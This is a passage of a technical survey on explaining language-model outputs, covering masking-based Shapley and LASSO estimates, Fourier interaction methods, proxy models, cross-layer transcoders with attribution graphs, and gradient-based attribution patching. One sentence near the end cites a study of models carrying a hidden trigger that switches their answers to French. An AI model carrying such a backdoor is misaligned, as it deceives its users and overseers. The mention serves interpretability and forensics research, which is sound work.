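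For 100 parts and a window of three, the method needs 784 model runs, or 396 if it stores the answers for inputs that recur in overlapping windows. It assumes that distant parts don't interact, which is often false for documents. If the opening and closing sentences state the same fact, the method never removes both at once, so each scores zero.

In the tests with lists of symptoms, a window of three symptoms tracked the Shapley values more consistently than leave-one-out did. But the lists were short, so the window covered a large share of the input. MExGen includes a related method, L-SHAP, which removes only units near the one it is scoring.

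### Fitting a sparse weighted sum

Another way to save runs is to assume that most parts of the input don't matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this idea to models that answer from a supplied text. They remove random sets of sentences, with every subset equally likely, and record the probability $p$ of the original answer each time. They convert it to $y=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a weighted sum better than a probability does. They then choose an intercept $b$ and one weight $w_j$ per sentence to minimise

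$$\sum_{i}\Bigl(y_i-b-\sum_{j\in S_i}w_j\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

where $S_i$ is the set of sentences kept in run $i$. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and a regression that uses it is called a LASSO. It sets many weights to exactly zero.

In one example, a text about Antarctica has 98 sentences and the method uses 32 runs. An ordinary regression would have 99 unknowns and only 32 equations, so infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly. The penalty selects a solution with few nonzero weights. This worked well because two sentences accounted for most of the answer and their effects were roughly additive.

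Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-3-8B with news summaries and encyclopedia questions. They called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of two or more. Usually only a handful of sentences were relevant, even in long texts. Like any leave-one-out measure, this count misses redundant sentences.

With 32 model runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, across three datasets. One of the two tests measured how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. ContextCite has an advantage on this test because it fits its weights to the same kind of data.

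On a different test, recovering the sentences with the largest leave-one-out effects, Liu and colleagues found that their combination of techniques did equally well with orders of magnitude less computation. However, with unlimited runs and no penalty, ContextCite's weights would be Banzhaf values of $y$, not leave-one-out effects. The Banzhaf value differs from the Shapley value by giving equal weight to every subset of the other parts, as *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) explains.

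### Searching for interactions

A weighted sum misses interactions such as the one between "not" and "good". The number of possible interactions is enormous, so methods that look for them also assume that few are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, express the value function as a Fourier transform, a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set of parts $T$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

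Each coefficient's sign flips if the input contains an odd number of the parts in $T$ and stays the same if the number is even. For "not good film", only two of the eight coefficients are nonzero: 0.5 for "not" and −0.5 for the pair "not" and "good". With both words present, the sum is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, the correct output.

Once the coefficients are known, other scores follow without further runs. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

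$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

which gives −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", as before. Only sets with an odd number of parts appear in this formula. Fumagalli and colleagues use this fact in their estimator, OddSHAP, which saves runs by fitting only the odd part of the value function.

SPEX finds the large coefficients with a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover messages garbled in transmission. Its masks follow a pattern that merges the coefficients into groups and reveals only each group's total. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them. SPEX then repeats the masks with certain parts switched, and the resulting changes in that coefficient's sign identify its set.

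For $n$ parts, the method needs about $C\,2^b\,t\log_2 n$ runs, where $t$ is roughly the largest number of parts in an interaction that it can identify. The experiments used $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$, which gives 30,720 runs for 256 parts. The method can handle around 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods stopped at about 20.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on GPT-4o mini, using a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley estimates attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the standard version of the puzzle.

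### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs further by adding a second assumption, hierarchy. It holds that when a large group of parts has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually have strong effects too. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random masks, with every subset equally likely, and run the model on each masked input.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
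3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which requires no further model runs, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in tests on film reviews and image captions.
4. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the original results, if this improves predictions on data held out from the fit.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and works from the leaves up. Suppose a tree first checks for "good" and returns 0 if it is missing. Otherwise it checks for "not" and returns −1 if it is present and +1 if it is missing. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the coefficients for terms that exclude the word being checked, and half their difference gives the coefficients for terms that include it. The lower split gives "not" a coefficient of 1. The other branch of the upper split is 0, so half the sum gives 0.5 for "not" and half the difference gives −0.5 for the pair "good"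 and "not".

Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they build up each interaction one part at a time. A tree usually splits on "not" or "good" only if the split improves its predictions, and a split further down can capture the interaction between the two words.

Butler and colleagues measure accuracy by R² on masked inputs. With $\hat v(S)$ for the surrogate's prediction and sums over all subsets, the formula is

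$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S[\hat v(S)-v(S)]^2}{\sum_S[v(S)-\bar v]^2}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average output. Because the full sum is too large to compute, they estimate R² from 1,000 new masks per input. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Parts | Parts per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | classifying film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | answering questions from several articles | sentences | 64–128 | Llama |
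| DROP | answering questions that need counting or arithmetic | words | 256–512 | Llama |
| MS-COCO | matching images and captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

The Llama models have 8 billion parameters according to the main text, but the appendix describes a model with 3 billion. DistilBERT and CLIP are much smaller.

On average, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than a LASSO without interactions, depending on the number of runs. The comparison uses a LASSO because Shapley values had predicted masked outputs much less accurately in earlier tests. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, partly because fitting the trees takes time.

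These savings still leave a large number of runs. The experiments used $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ parts, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. For 256 parts and $\alpha=8$, that is

$$8\times256\times8=16{,}384$$

runs for one explanation, compared with 257 for leave-one-out. Even $\alpha=2$ takes 4,096. If the parts are sentences of 30 tokens and each run keeps half of them, 16,384 runs read about 63 million tokens. At the GPT-4o price used earlier, the input alone would cost about $157.

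Later methods also aim to reduce the number of model runs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* presents ProxySHAP, which explained an output of the image-and-text model SigLIP-2 with 2,048 runs. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports tests on artificial value functions with ten parts and interactions among up to three of them. With 512 runs, its estimator had an error of 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. It also needed fewer runs than ProxySPEX to reach the same accuracy. Ten parts have only 1,024 subsets, so 512 runs could cover up to half of them. A long document has far too many subsets for that.

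### Evidence for sparsity and hierarchy

Evidence for sparsity comes from several kinds of model. ContextCite's counts of relevant sentences support it, and SPEX and ProxySPEX predict masked outputs well with a tiny fraction of the possible coefficients. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that interactions in language models are highly sparse, but notes that extracting them takes exponential computation in the worst case. Most of the detailed tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

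There is less direct evidence for hierarchy. Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from the film reviews and image captions and ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one part at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets did. For the pair "not" and "good", the figure is 50%, because "not" has a nonzero coefficient and "good" does not. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which are not large generative models. ProxySPEX's good results on Llama are indirect evidence that hierarchy holds there too.

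The sparsity assumption fails for some ordinary questions. If a model has to count the favourable reviews in a list of 200, every review matters a little. A LASSO fitted to 32 runs would set most of the reviews' weights to zero, wrongly implying that the model had ignored them.

An input can also be sparse without being hierarchical. For example, the input could be a text in which six people each flip a light switch once, followed by the question of whether the light is on. If the model answers correctly for every subset of flips, its output depends only on whether the number of flips is even or odd. The Fourier transform then has a single nonzero coefficient, the one for all six flips together.

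No smaller group of flips helps predict the answer, so a tree's first split doesn't improve its predictions, and nothing guides the choice of split. In Butler and colleagues' simulations with ten random five-part interactions and no smaller ones, boosted trees also predicted the output poorly. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, but its experiments limited interactions to about five parts, fewer than the six here.

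A high R² can also hide errors on inputs close to the original. When every subset is equally likely, about 95% of masks on a 256-part input keep between 112 and 144 parts, so R² mostly measures how well the surrogate predicts the model when about half the input is missing. Suppose a contract grants a refund only if ten conditions in different sentences all hold. About one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten sentences, or about 16 of the 16,384 runs. A surrogate could miss this rule and still have a high R², even though the rule decides the answer on the full contract.

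## Explaining a smaller or simplified model in place of the large one

Every method in the previous section still runs the large model on each masked input. Another way to save computation is to run a substitute. This can be a proxy model, which is smaller and needs fewer operations per run, or a copy of the large model with some of its layers replaced by ones that are easier to read. The explanation then describes the substitute, and applying it to the large model, the target, relies on an argument:

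1. The substitute behaves like the target.
2. Models that behave alike do so for like reasons.
3. An explanation of the substitute therefore serves for the target.

### When an explanation transfers

Two models can behave alike on ordinary inputs but rely on different parts of them. Suppose two models judge film reviews, and the first responds only to the word "wonderful" and the second only to the phrase "five stars". Both output 1, for positive, on "A wonderful film, five stars". They will also agree on many other reviews, because enthusiastic reviewers often use both expressions. But the leave-one-out effect of "wonderful" is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and the reverse is true of "five stars". An explanation of either model is therefore completely wrong about the other.

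The difference shows up on masked inputs, where the two outputs diverge as soon as "wonderful" is missing. This suggests a stricter first premise, that the outputs of the substitute and the target differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every masked copy of an input. Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are differences of the form $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, or weighted averages of them. Each term in a difference varies by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two models, so their scores differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. A close enough match on masked copies therefore makes the second premise unnecessary for input scores. But checking every copy would take all the runs of the target that the substitute was meant to save, so in practice researchers check a sample.

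No such guarantee covers a model's internal steps. One program can add the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. They return the same result for every $n$, but a description of the first program's steps does not describe the second correctly. Simplified copies therefore depend on the second premise much more than small proxy models do.

### Smaller models from the same family

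In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues use a proxy model to estimate leave-one-out effects. The target first writes an answer $R$ to a question $Q$ from a text $C$. The proxy then computes how likely it would be to give that same answer with and without each source $s_i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \log p_{\text{proxy}}(R \mid Q, C) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

The proxy does not have to produce the target's answer itself, because even a small model that would have answered wrongly may assign that answer a much lower probability once a certain sentence is removed. If the target has $P$ parameters and the proxy has $P'$, the computation falls by a factor of $P/P'$. For a target with 70 billion parameters, the factor is about 9 with an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 70 with a 1-billion-parameter one.

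The main test used Llama 3.1 70B as the target and smaller Llama models as proxies, on HotpotQA's encyclopedia questions. The target's sentence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those of the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of the 1-billion-parameter model. Because a few sentences with very large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, these results mainly show that the models rely on the same few sentences. They are weaker evidence of how well the models agree on the rest.

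The calculation ran more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out scoring when it combined a proxy with key-value caching and scored paragraphs before sentences. Explaining an answer then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Smaller proxies ranked sources less accurately, but still better than many baselines that used far more computation.

The type of task probably helped, since all three datasets in *AttriBoT* consist of questions about a supplied text. In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences that support each answer, and the shortcuts lost less accuracy when measured against these human labels than against the target's own scores. One likely reason is that the answer appears in only one or two places, which any competent person or model has to use. When a text contains several clues that are each sufficient, as in the film review, two models can more easily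 rely on different ones.

### Screening a proxy before using it

A separate team, Liu and colleagues in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, test a proxy on the task before relying on it. They define the fidelity $q$ of an explanation as the share of masked copies on which its surrogate predicts the target's actual output. For a sample of inputs on which the two models give the same answer, they explain both models and compare how well each explanation predicts the target:

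$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{target}}(x_i)$$

A positive average means the proxy's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. After each new input, the procedure computes a 95% confidence interval for the average. The proxy passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if the whole interval is below. Otherwise, the procedure tries another input, up to 50 in total. A proxy with no clear result by then also fails.

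Even after a proxy passes, the user checks it on every new input by running both models once. If their answers agree, the user explains the proxy. Otherwise, the user explains the target, which takes the full amount of computation.

Results on high-school chemistry questions show why this second check matters. The table lists how often LIME explanations of different models correctly predicted GPT-4o's outputs on masked questions.

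| Model explained | All questions | Questions on which it agreed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o itself | 80.4% | 80.4% |

Restricting the comparison to questions with matching answers helped the smallest models most. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model only just exceeded 72.4%, nine tenths of GPT-4o's score, with a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. Proxies did better in subjects such as psychology and world history. Liu and colleagues suggest that science questions often require exact calculation, where a small difference in ability can change the answer, while the social sciences depend more on general reading comprehension.

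Across the three main tasks, the screening had an average precision of 98.9%, so almost every proxy that passed did reach the 90% level on the full dataset. Checking the interval after every new input gives a weak proxy extra chances to pass by luck, but the high precision indicates that this did little harm here. The screening also rejected some adequate proxies. Its recall, the share of adequate proxies that it accepted, ranged from 76% to 97%.

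The reported saving for GPT-4o is 90.5%, which matches the average from the paper's cost ratios when the small model runs on the user's own hardware and is counted as free. With the best small model at commercial prices, the average falls to about 87%. With a free small model, the saving was 93% for classifying film reviews but 82% for multiple-choice questions, probably because disagreements sent more of those questions back to GPT-4o.

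Screening can require up to 50 full explanations of the target, which could cancel the entire saving for the validation set of 50 inputs described earlier. Screening makes sense for a user with hundreds or thousands of inputs of the same kind.

The check on each input compares the models' answers but not how they reach them, so the two film-review models would pass it on "A wonderful film, five stars". The earlier test on the task would catch this problem if it were common, because an explanation based on "wonderful" would predict the other model's masked outputs badly. But that test measures an average, so it can miss a few inputs on which the models give the same answer for different reasons.

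Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small and large models may diverge on tasks that need very strong reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. They expect the fallback to keep the explanations accurate, though with smaller savings. But the fallback helps only when the two models give different answers. If the small model guesses the right option on a multiple-choice question, the answers match and its explanation is accepted.

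### Using the small model only to narrow the search

A more cautious approach lets the proxy decide which parts of the text deserve attention and leaves the final scores to the target. In *AttriBoT*, the proxy scores all sources, the method keeps the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest scores, and the target computes leave-one-out scores on the shortened text. The number of operations, in the same notation as before, is

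$$2P'T\,|C|\,(|C|-1) + 2PT\,\alpha|C|\,(\alpha|C|-1)$$

The first term is the proxy's work on the full text, and the second is the target's work on the shortened text.

With 100 sentences, an 8-billion-parameter proxy and a 70-billion-parameter target, keeping ten sentences for the target to rescore takes about an eighth of the computation of exact scoring. The proxy accounts for nearly all of that computation, so rescoring adds little. In the experiments, Llama 8B's top ten contained 85% of the sources with outlying scores in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the target never scored the other 15%.

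Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, apply the same idea to single words in long documents. They argue that replacing the target entirely with a proxy risks unfaithful explanations, so they use the proxy only to narrow down the document. They run LIME with the proxy on the document's paragraphs and keep the highest-scoring ones, then do the same with the sentences inside them, until the remaining region is short enough. They then run the target on copies of the document that omit each word in that region with probability one half and keep all the text outside it.

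Focus-LIME was tested on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The test removed up to 100 of the highest-ranked words and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For GPT-4o on contracts, the average fall was 0.481 with Focus-LIME and 0.489 with a version without the proxy. It was 0 for both plain LIME with 1,000 masked copies and an explanation taken entirely from the proxy with 10,000 copies.

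The two zeros are weak evidence that the proxy processes contracts differently from GPT-4o. A contract in *Focus-LIME* can have 6,000 words, so even 10,000 copies provide fewer than two copies per coefficient. Plain LIME failed just as badly on GPT-4o itself, which suggests that the number of words was the main problem. The close match between 0.481 and 0.489 is more informative, because it indicates that the proxy can find the relevant region about as well as a search without a proxy. As with the sliding window, the final scores can still miss a clause that is repeated in the text left in place.

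These tests leave out reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before answering. The 12 models in the screening study date from 2024 and answer directly, and the Focus-LIME tests on long documents used two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, as targets. In a reasoning model, removing a sentence from the text can change the intermediate steps and, through them, the answer. A proxy that scores only the final answer misses this effect. If the proxy first reads the target's original steps, those steps may make the answer nearly certain whichever sentences are removed, so every sentence could appear unimportant.

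### Replacing layers with readable ones

A simplified copy keeps much of the large model but replaces parts that are hard to interpret, so that attribution scores can refer to recognisable concepts inside the model. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer normally has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. The units of an MLP, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so a score for one neuron may mean little to a reader.

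Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, train a second network to imitate the MLPs. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, are numerous, but training penalises the network for activating many at once. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as the state of Texas. With $x^\ell$ for the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

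$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell} a^k$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum includes earlier layers because each feature can write to its own layer and to all later ones.

Training such a network takes substantial computation, but users need to do it only once and can then explain any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

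A replacement model is the original model with its MLPs swapped for the imitations. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded the easiest cases by selecting prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still reports about 50% for full replacement.

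The match can be much closer on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the study's own prompts. A match rate therefore applies only to a particular model, copy and set of prompts.

One reason for mismatches is that errors accumulate. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with two changes. They freeze the attention patterns, along with the factors that rescale the model's internal signals, at their values in the original run. They also add an error term to each layer, equal to the gap between the real MLP's output and the imitation:

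$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$$

The local copy matches the original exactly on that prompt because an error term makes up for whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. For example, if an MLP outputs 5 and the features account for 4, the error term is 1. If an experimenter then switches off an earlier feature, the error term stays at 1, although the gap between the real MLP's output and what the features account for might have changed.

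### Attribution graphs and what they hide

With attention and rescaling frozen, the signal into each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The attribution score of feature $s$ for feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. A single backward pass from $t$ gives its scores for all earlier features at once. The number of passes thus grows with the number of active features and not with the number of possible subsets. The scores into $t$, including those from the prompt's words and the error terms, add up to its total input before JumpReLU.

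The result is an attribution graph, a network of scores leading from the words of the prompt to the output. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for their first letter, and these features feed into others that promote "DAG".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the scores and rescale them so that the links into each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these values, the influence along paths of every length is

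$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers then drop the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing links but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt.

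The error terms sometimes hide what a user wants to know. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

With attention frozen, the graph records what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributed its answer, "B", to a feature that is active on text following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified the date next to that letter as correct, because the model had used attention to select it.

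### Whether the copy keeps the original mechanism

The strongest check on an attribution graph is an intervention in the original model. For example, researchers suppressed the Texas feature and activated one for California, and the original model then output "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such tests are partly independent of the simplified copy, because the original model produces the result even though the features come from the copy. A bad copy would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

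Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in the graph and measuring the change in later features. The graph's predicted influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They note, however, that with attention frozen, the experiment is almost bound to confirm the direct link between two features, so the meaningful test is whether the later effects also appear.

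The local copy did less well in another experiment, in which researchers made the same change in the copy and in the original model and compared the effects on the two models' internal states. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer.

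*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a copy can reproduce every output and still get the steps wrong. It uses a tiny network with four inputs, each +1 or −1, that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

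ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer combines the results as $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and the output is 1.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly but activated no features in the second. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer, and these features wrote directly to the final output. In the real network, the second layer depends on the results of the first, and removing the second layer's neuron destroys the answer. A graph drawn from the transcoder would leave out the second layer's step.

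The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's combined output vector across all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, while two separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature also writes to a later layer than when a new feature becomes active there.

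The study's longer online version finds signs of the same effect in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer did not show this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the attribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true steps these models carry out.

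A reader of that version objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two different mechanisms can make the same predictions on those inputs too, and that the copy is meant to show how the model reaches its answer. The objection is reasonable if the graph only has to predict behaviour, but weaker if someone wants to know whether a model worked through a problem or looked up the answer.

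Separate transcoders for each layer also have problems. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 of them on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each transcoder's Jacobian, a table of how strongly every output responds to a small change in every input, with that of the MLP it imitates. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Almost all of that similarity came from features that each closely copied a single MLP neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

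Most of the features also disappeared when the training was repeated, which makes them a doubtful guide to what the original model computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on this layer with a million features each, differing only in their random starting values. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were again copies of single neurons.

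They also built a simpler copy from the layer's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token and training a linear correction for the rest. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns in order to reduce its reconstruction error may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

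Transcoders still have an advantage with very specific concepts. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and single neurons almost never were. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate units. Their comparison of Jacobians covers only small changes, so it doesn't show how the copies respond when someone switches a feature off.

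A possible remedy is to train the copy to match more than the original's outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for differences between the copy's derivatives and the original's. This would train the copy to respond to small input changes as the original does, which is a stricter requirement than producing the same outputs. Two models can still have the same derivatives but different internal steps, so interventions in the original model would remain necessary.

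## Gradients as a one-pass estimate of removing or replacing a part

The large model's gradients provide estimates of attribution scores without masked runs or a second model. Multiplying a gradient by the size of a real change, such as removing a word, estimates how much that change affects the output.

### The first-order estimate

Let $f$ be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let $x_i$ be the list of numbers that represents part $i$ inside the model. Removing the part means replacing $x_i$ with some neutral list $x_i'$, for example all zeros. With $\delta_i = x_i' - x_i$ for the change, a Taylor expansion gives the new output as

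$$f(x + \delta_i) = f(x) + \delta_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_i\,\delta_i + \cdots$$

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. $H_i$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x+\delta_i) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

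The estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of $x_i$. Otherwise, the main part of the error grows with the square of the change in $x_i$. The method therefore works best for small changes, but removing a word is often a large change.

A single backward pass computes the gradient for every input token and every internal value. It works from the output back to the input, multiplying the gradient at each layer by the derivatives of the next layer down. Each part's score then takes only a few more multiplications.

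A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient estimate takes about as much as three forward passes, however many parts there are. For the earlier text of 100 sentences, exact leave-one-out scoring takes 33 times as much computation as the gradient estimate. If the parts are the text's 3,000 tokens, it takes about 1,000 times as much.

Each backward pass explains only one number, such as the log-probability of a whole answer. Explaining each of 200 answer tokens separately takes 200 backward passes.

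### Gradient times input

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its layers can process. If an embedding of all zeros stands for a missing token, the estimate for token $t$ with embedding $e_t$ becomes

$$\text{score}_t = e_t \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t}$$

This is gradient times input. *ABLE* (2026) uses it on multiple-choice questions to score how much each word of the question contributes to the log-probability of each option, partly because the method takes little computation.

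The reference score here is the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, which may differ from the effect of deleting the word. Using $e_t - e_{\text{mask}}$ in place of $e_t$ would instead estimate the effect of replacing the word with a mask placeholder.

### Attribution patching

The same formula applies to components inside the model. Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation with the value from another input and rerunning the later layers. A standard example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, and the right completion is "John".

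The output $M$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the first. If $M$ rises, that head carries information about who gave the bag. Each head at each token position requires a separate run.

In 2023 Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once:

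$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation of the component, and the gradient comes from the run on the second prompt. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 patches. Nanda estimates that the method reduces computation by a factor of 30,000.

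Larger models have far more components. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, and exact patching would need a run for each (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

The method also works on features from a sparse autoencoder. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a hidden trigger that makes them answer in French, and estimates the effect of switching off a feature with activity $h$ as $-h\,\partial M/\partial h$. It uses this estimate as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that switch features off or turn them up.

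### Saturation

The estimate can fail badly when an output has levelled off. Suppose a text contains two redundant clues, and the probability of the right answer is

$$p = \sigma(5a + 5b - 3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the clue is present and 0 if it is missing. The probability is 0.999 with both clues, 0.881 with one and 0.047 with neither.

With both clues present, removing one lowers $p$ by 0.118. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $5p(1-p)$, or 0.0046, so the estimate is about 26 times too small. This happens because the curve is almost flat where the gradient is measured and becomes steep only further down. The estimate is even worse for removing both clues, because gradient scores add. Their sum is 0.009, while the true fall is 0.952.

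The gradient's accuracy depends on the starting point. With neither clue present, adding one raises $p$ by 0.833, and the gradient there gives 0.226, which is too small by a factor of less than four. Activation patching can also go in either direction. Nanda points out that restoring a component in the altered run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while disrupting it in the original run tests whether it is necessary. When components are redundant, each may be sufficient even though none is necessary.

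The gradient's accuracy also depends on the choice of output. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $5a+5b-3$, which is linear, so the gradient gives each clue's exact effect, 5. Nanda recommends logit differences over probabilities for tasks with two possible answers. Logit differences avoid saturation in the final conversion to probabilities but not in earlier layers.

### Integrated gradients

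Instead of taking the gradient only at the input, one can average it along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and move in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

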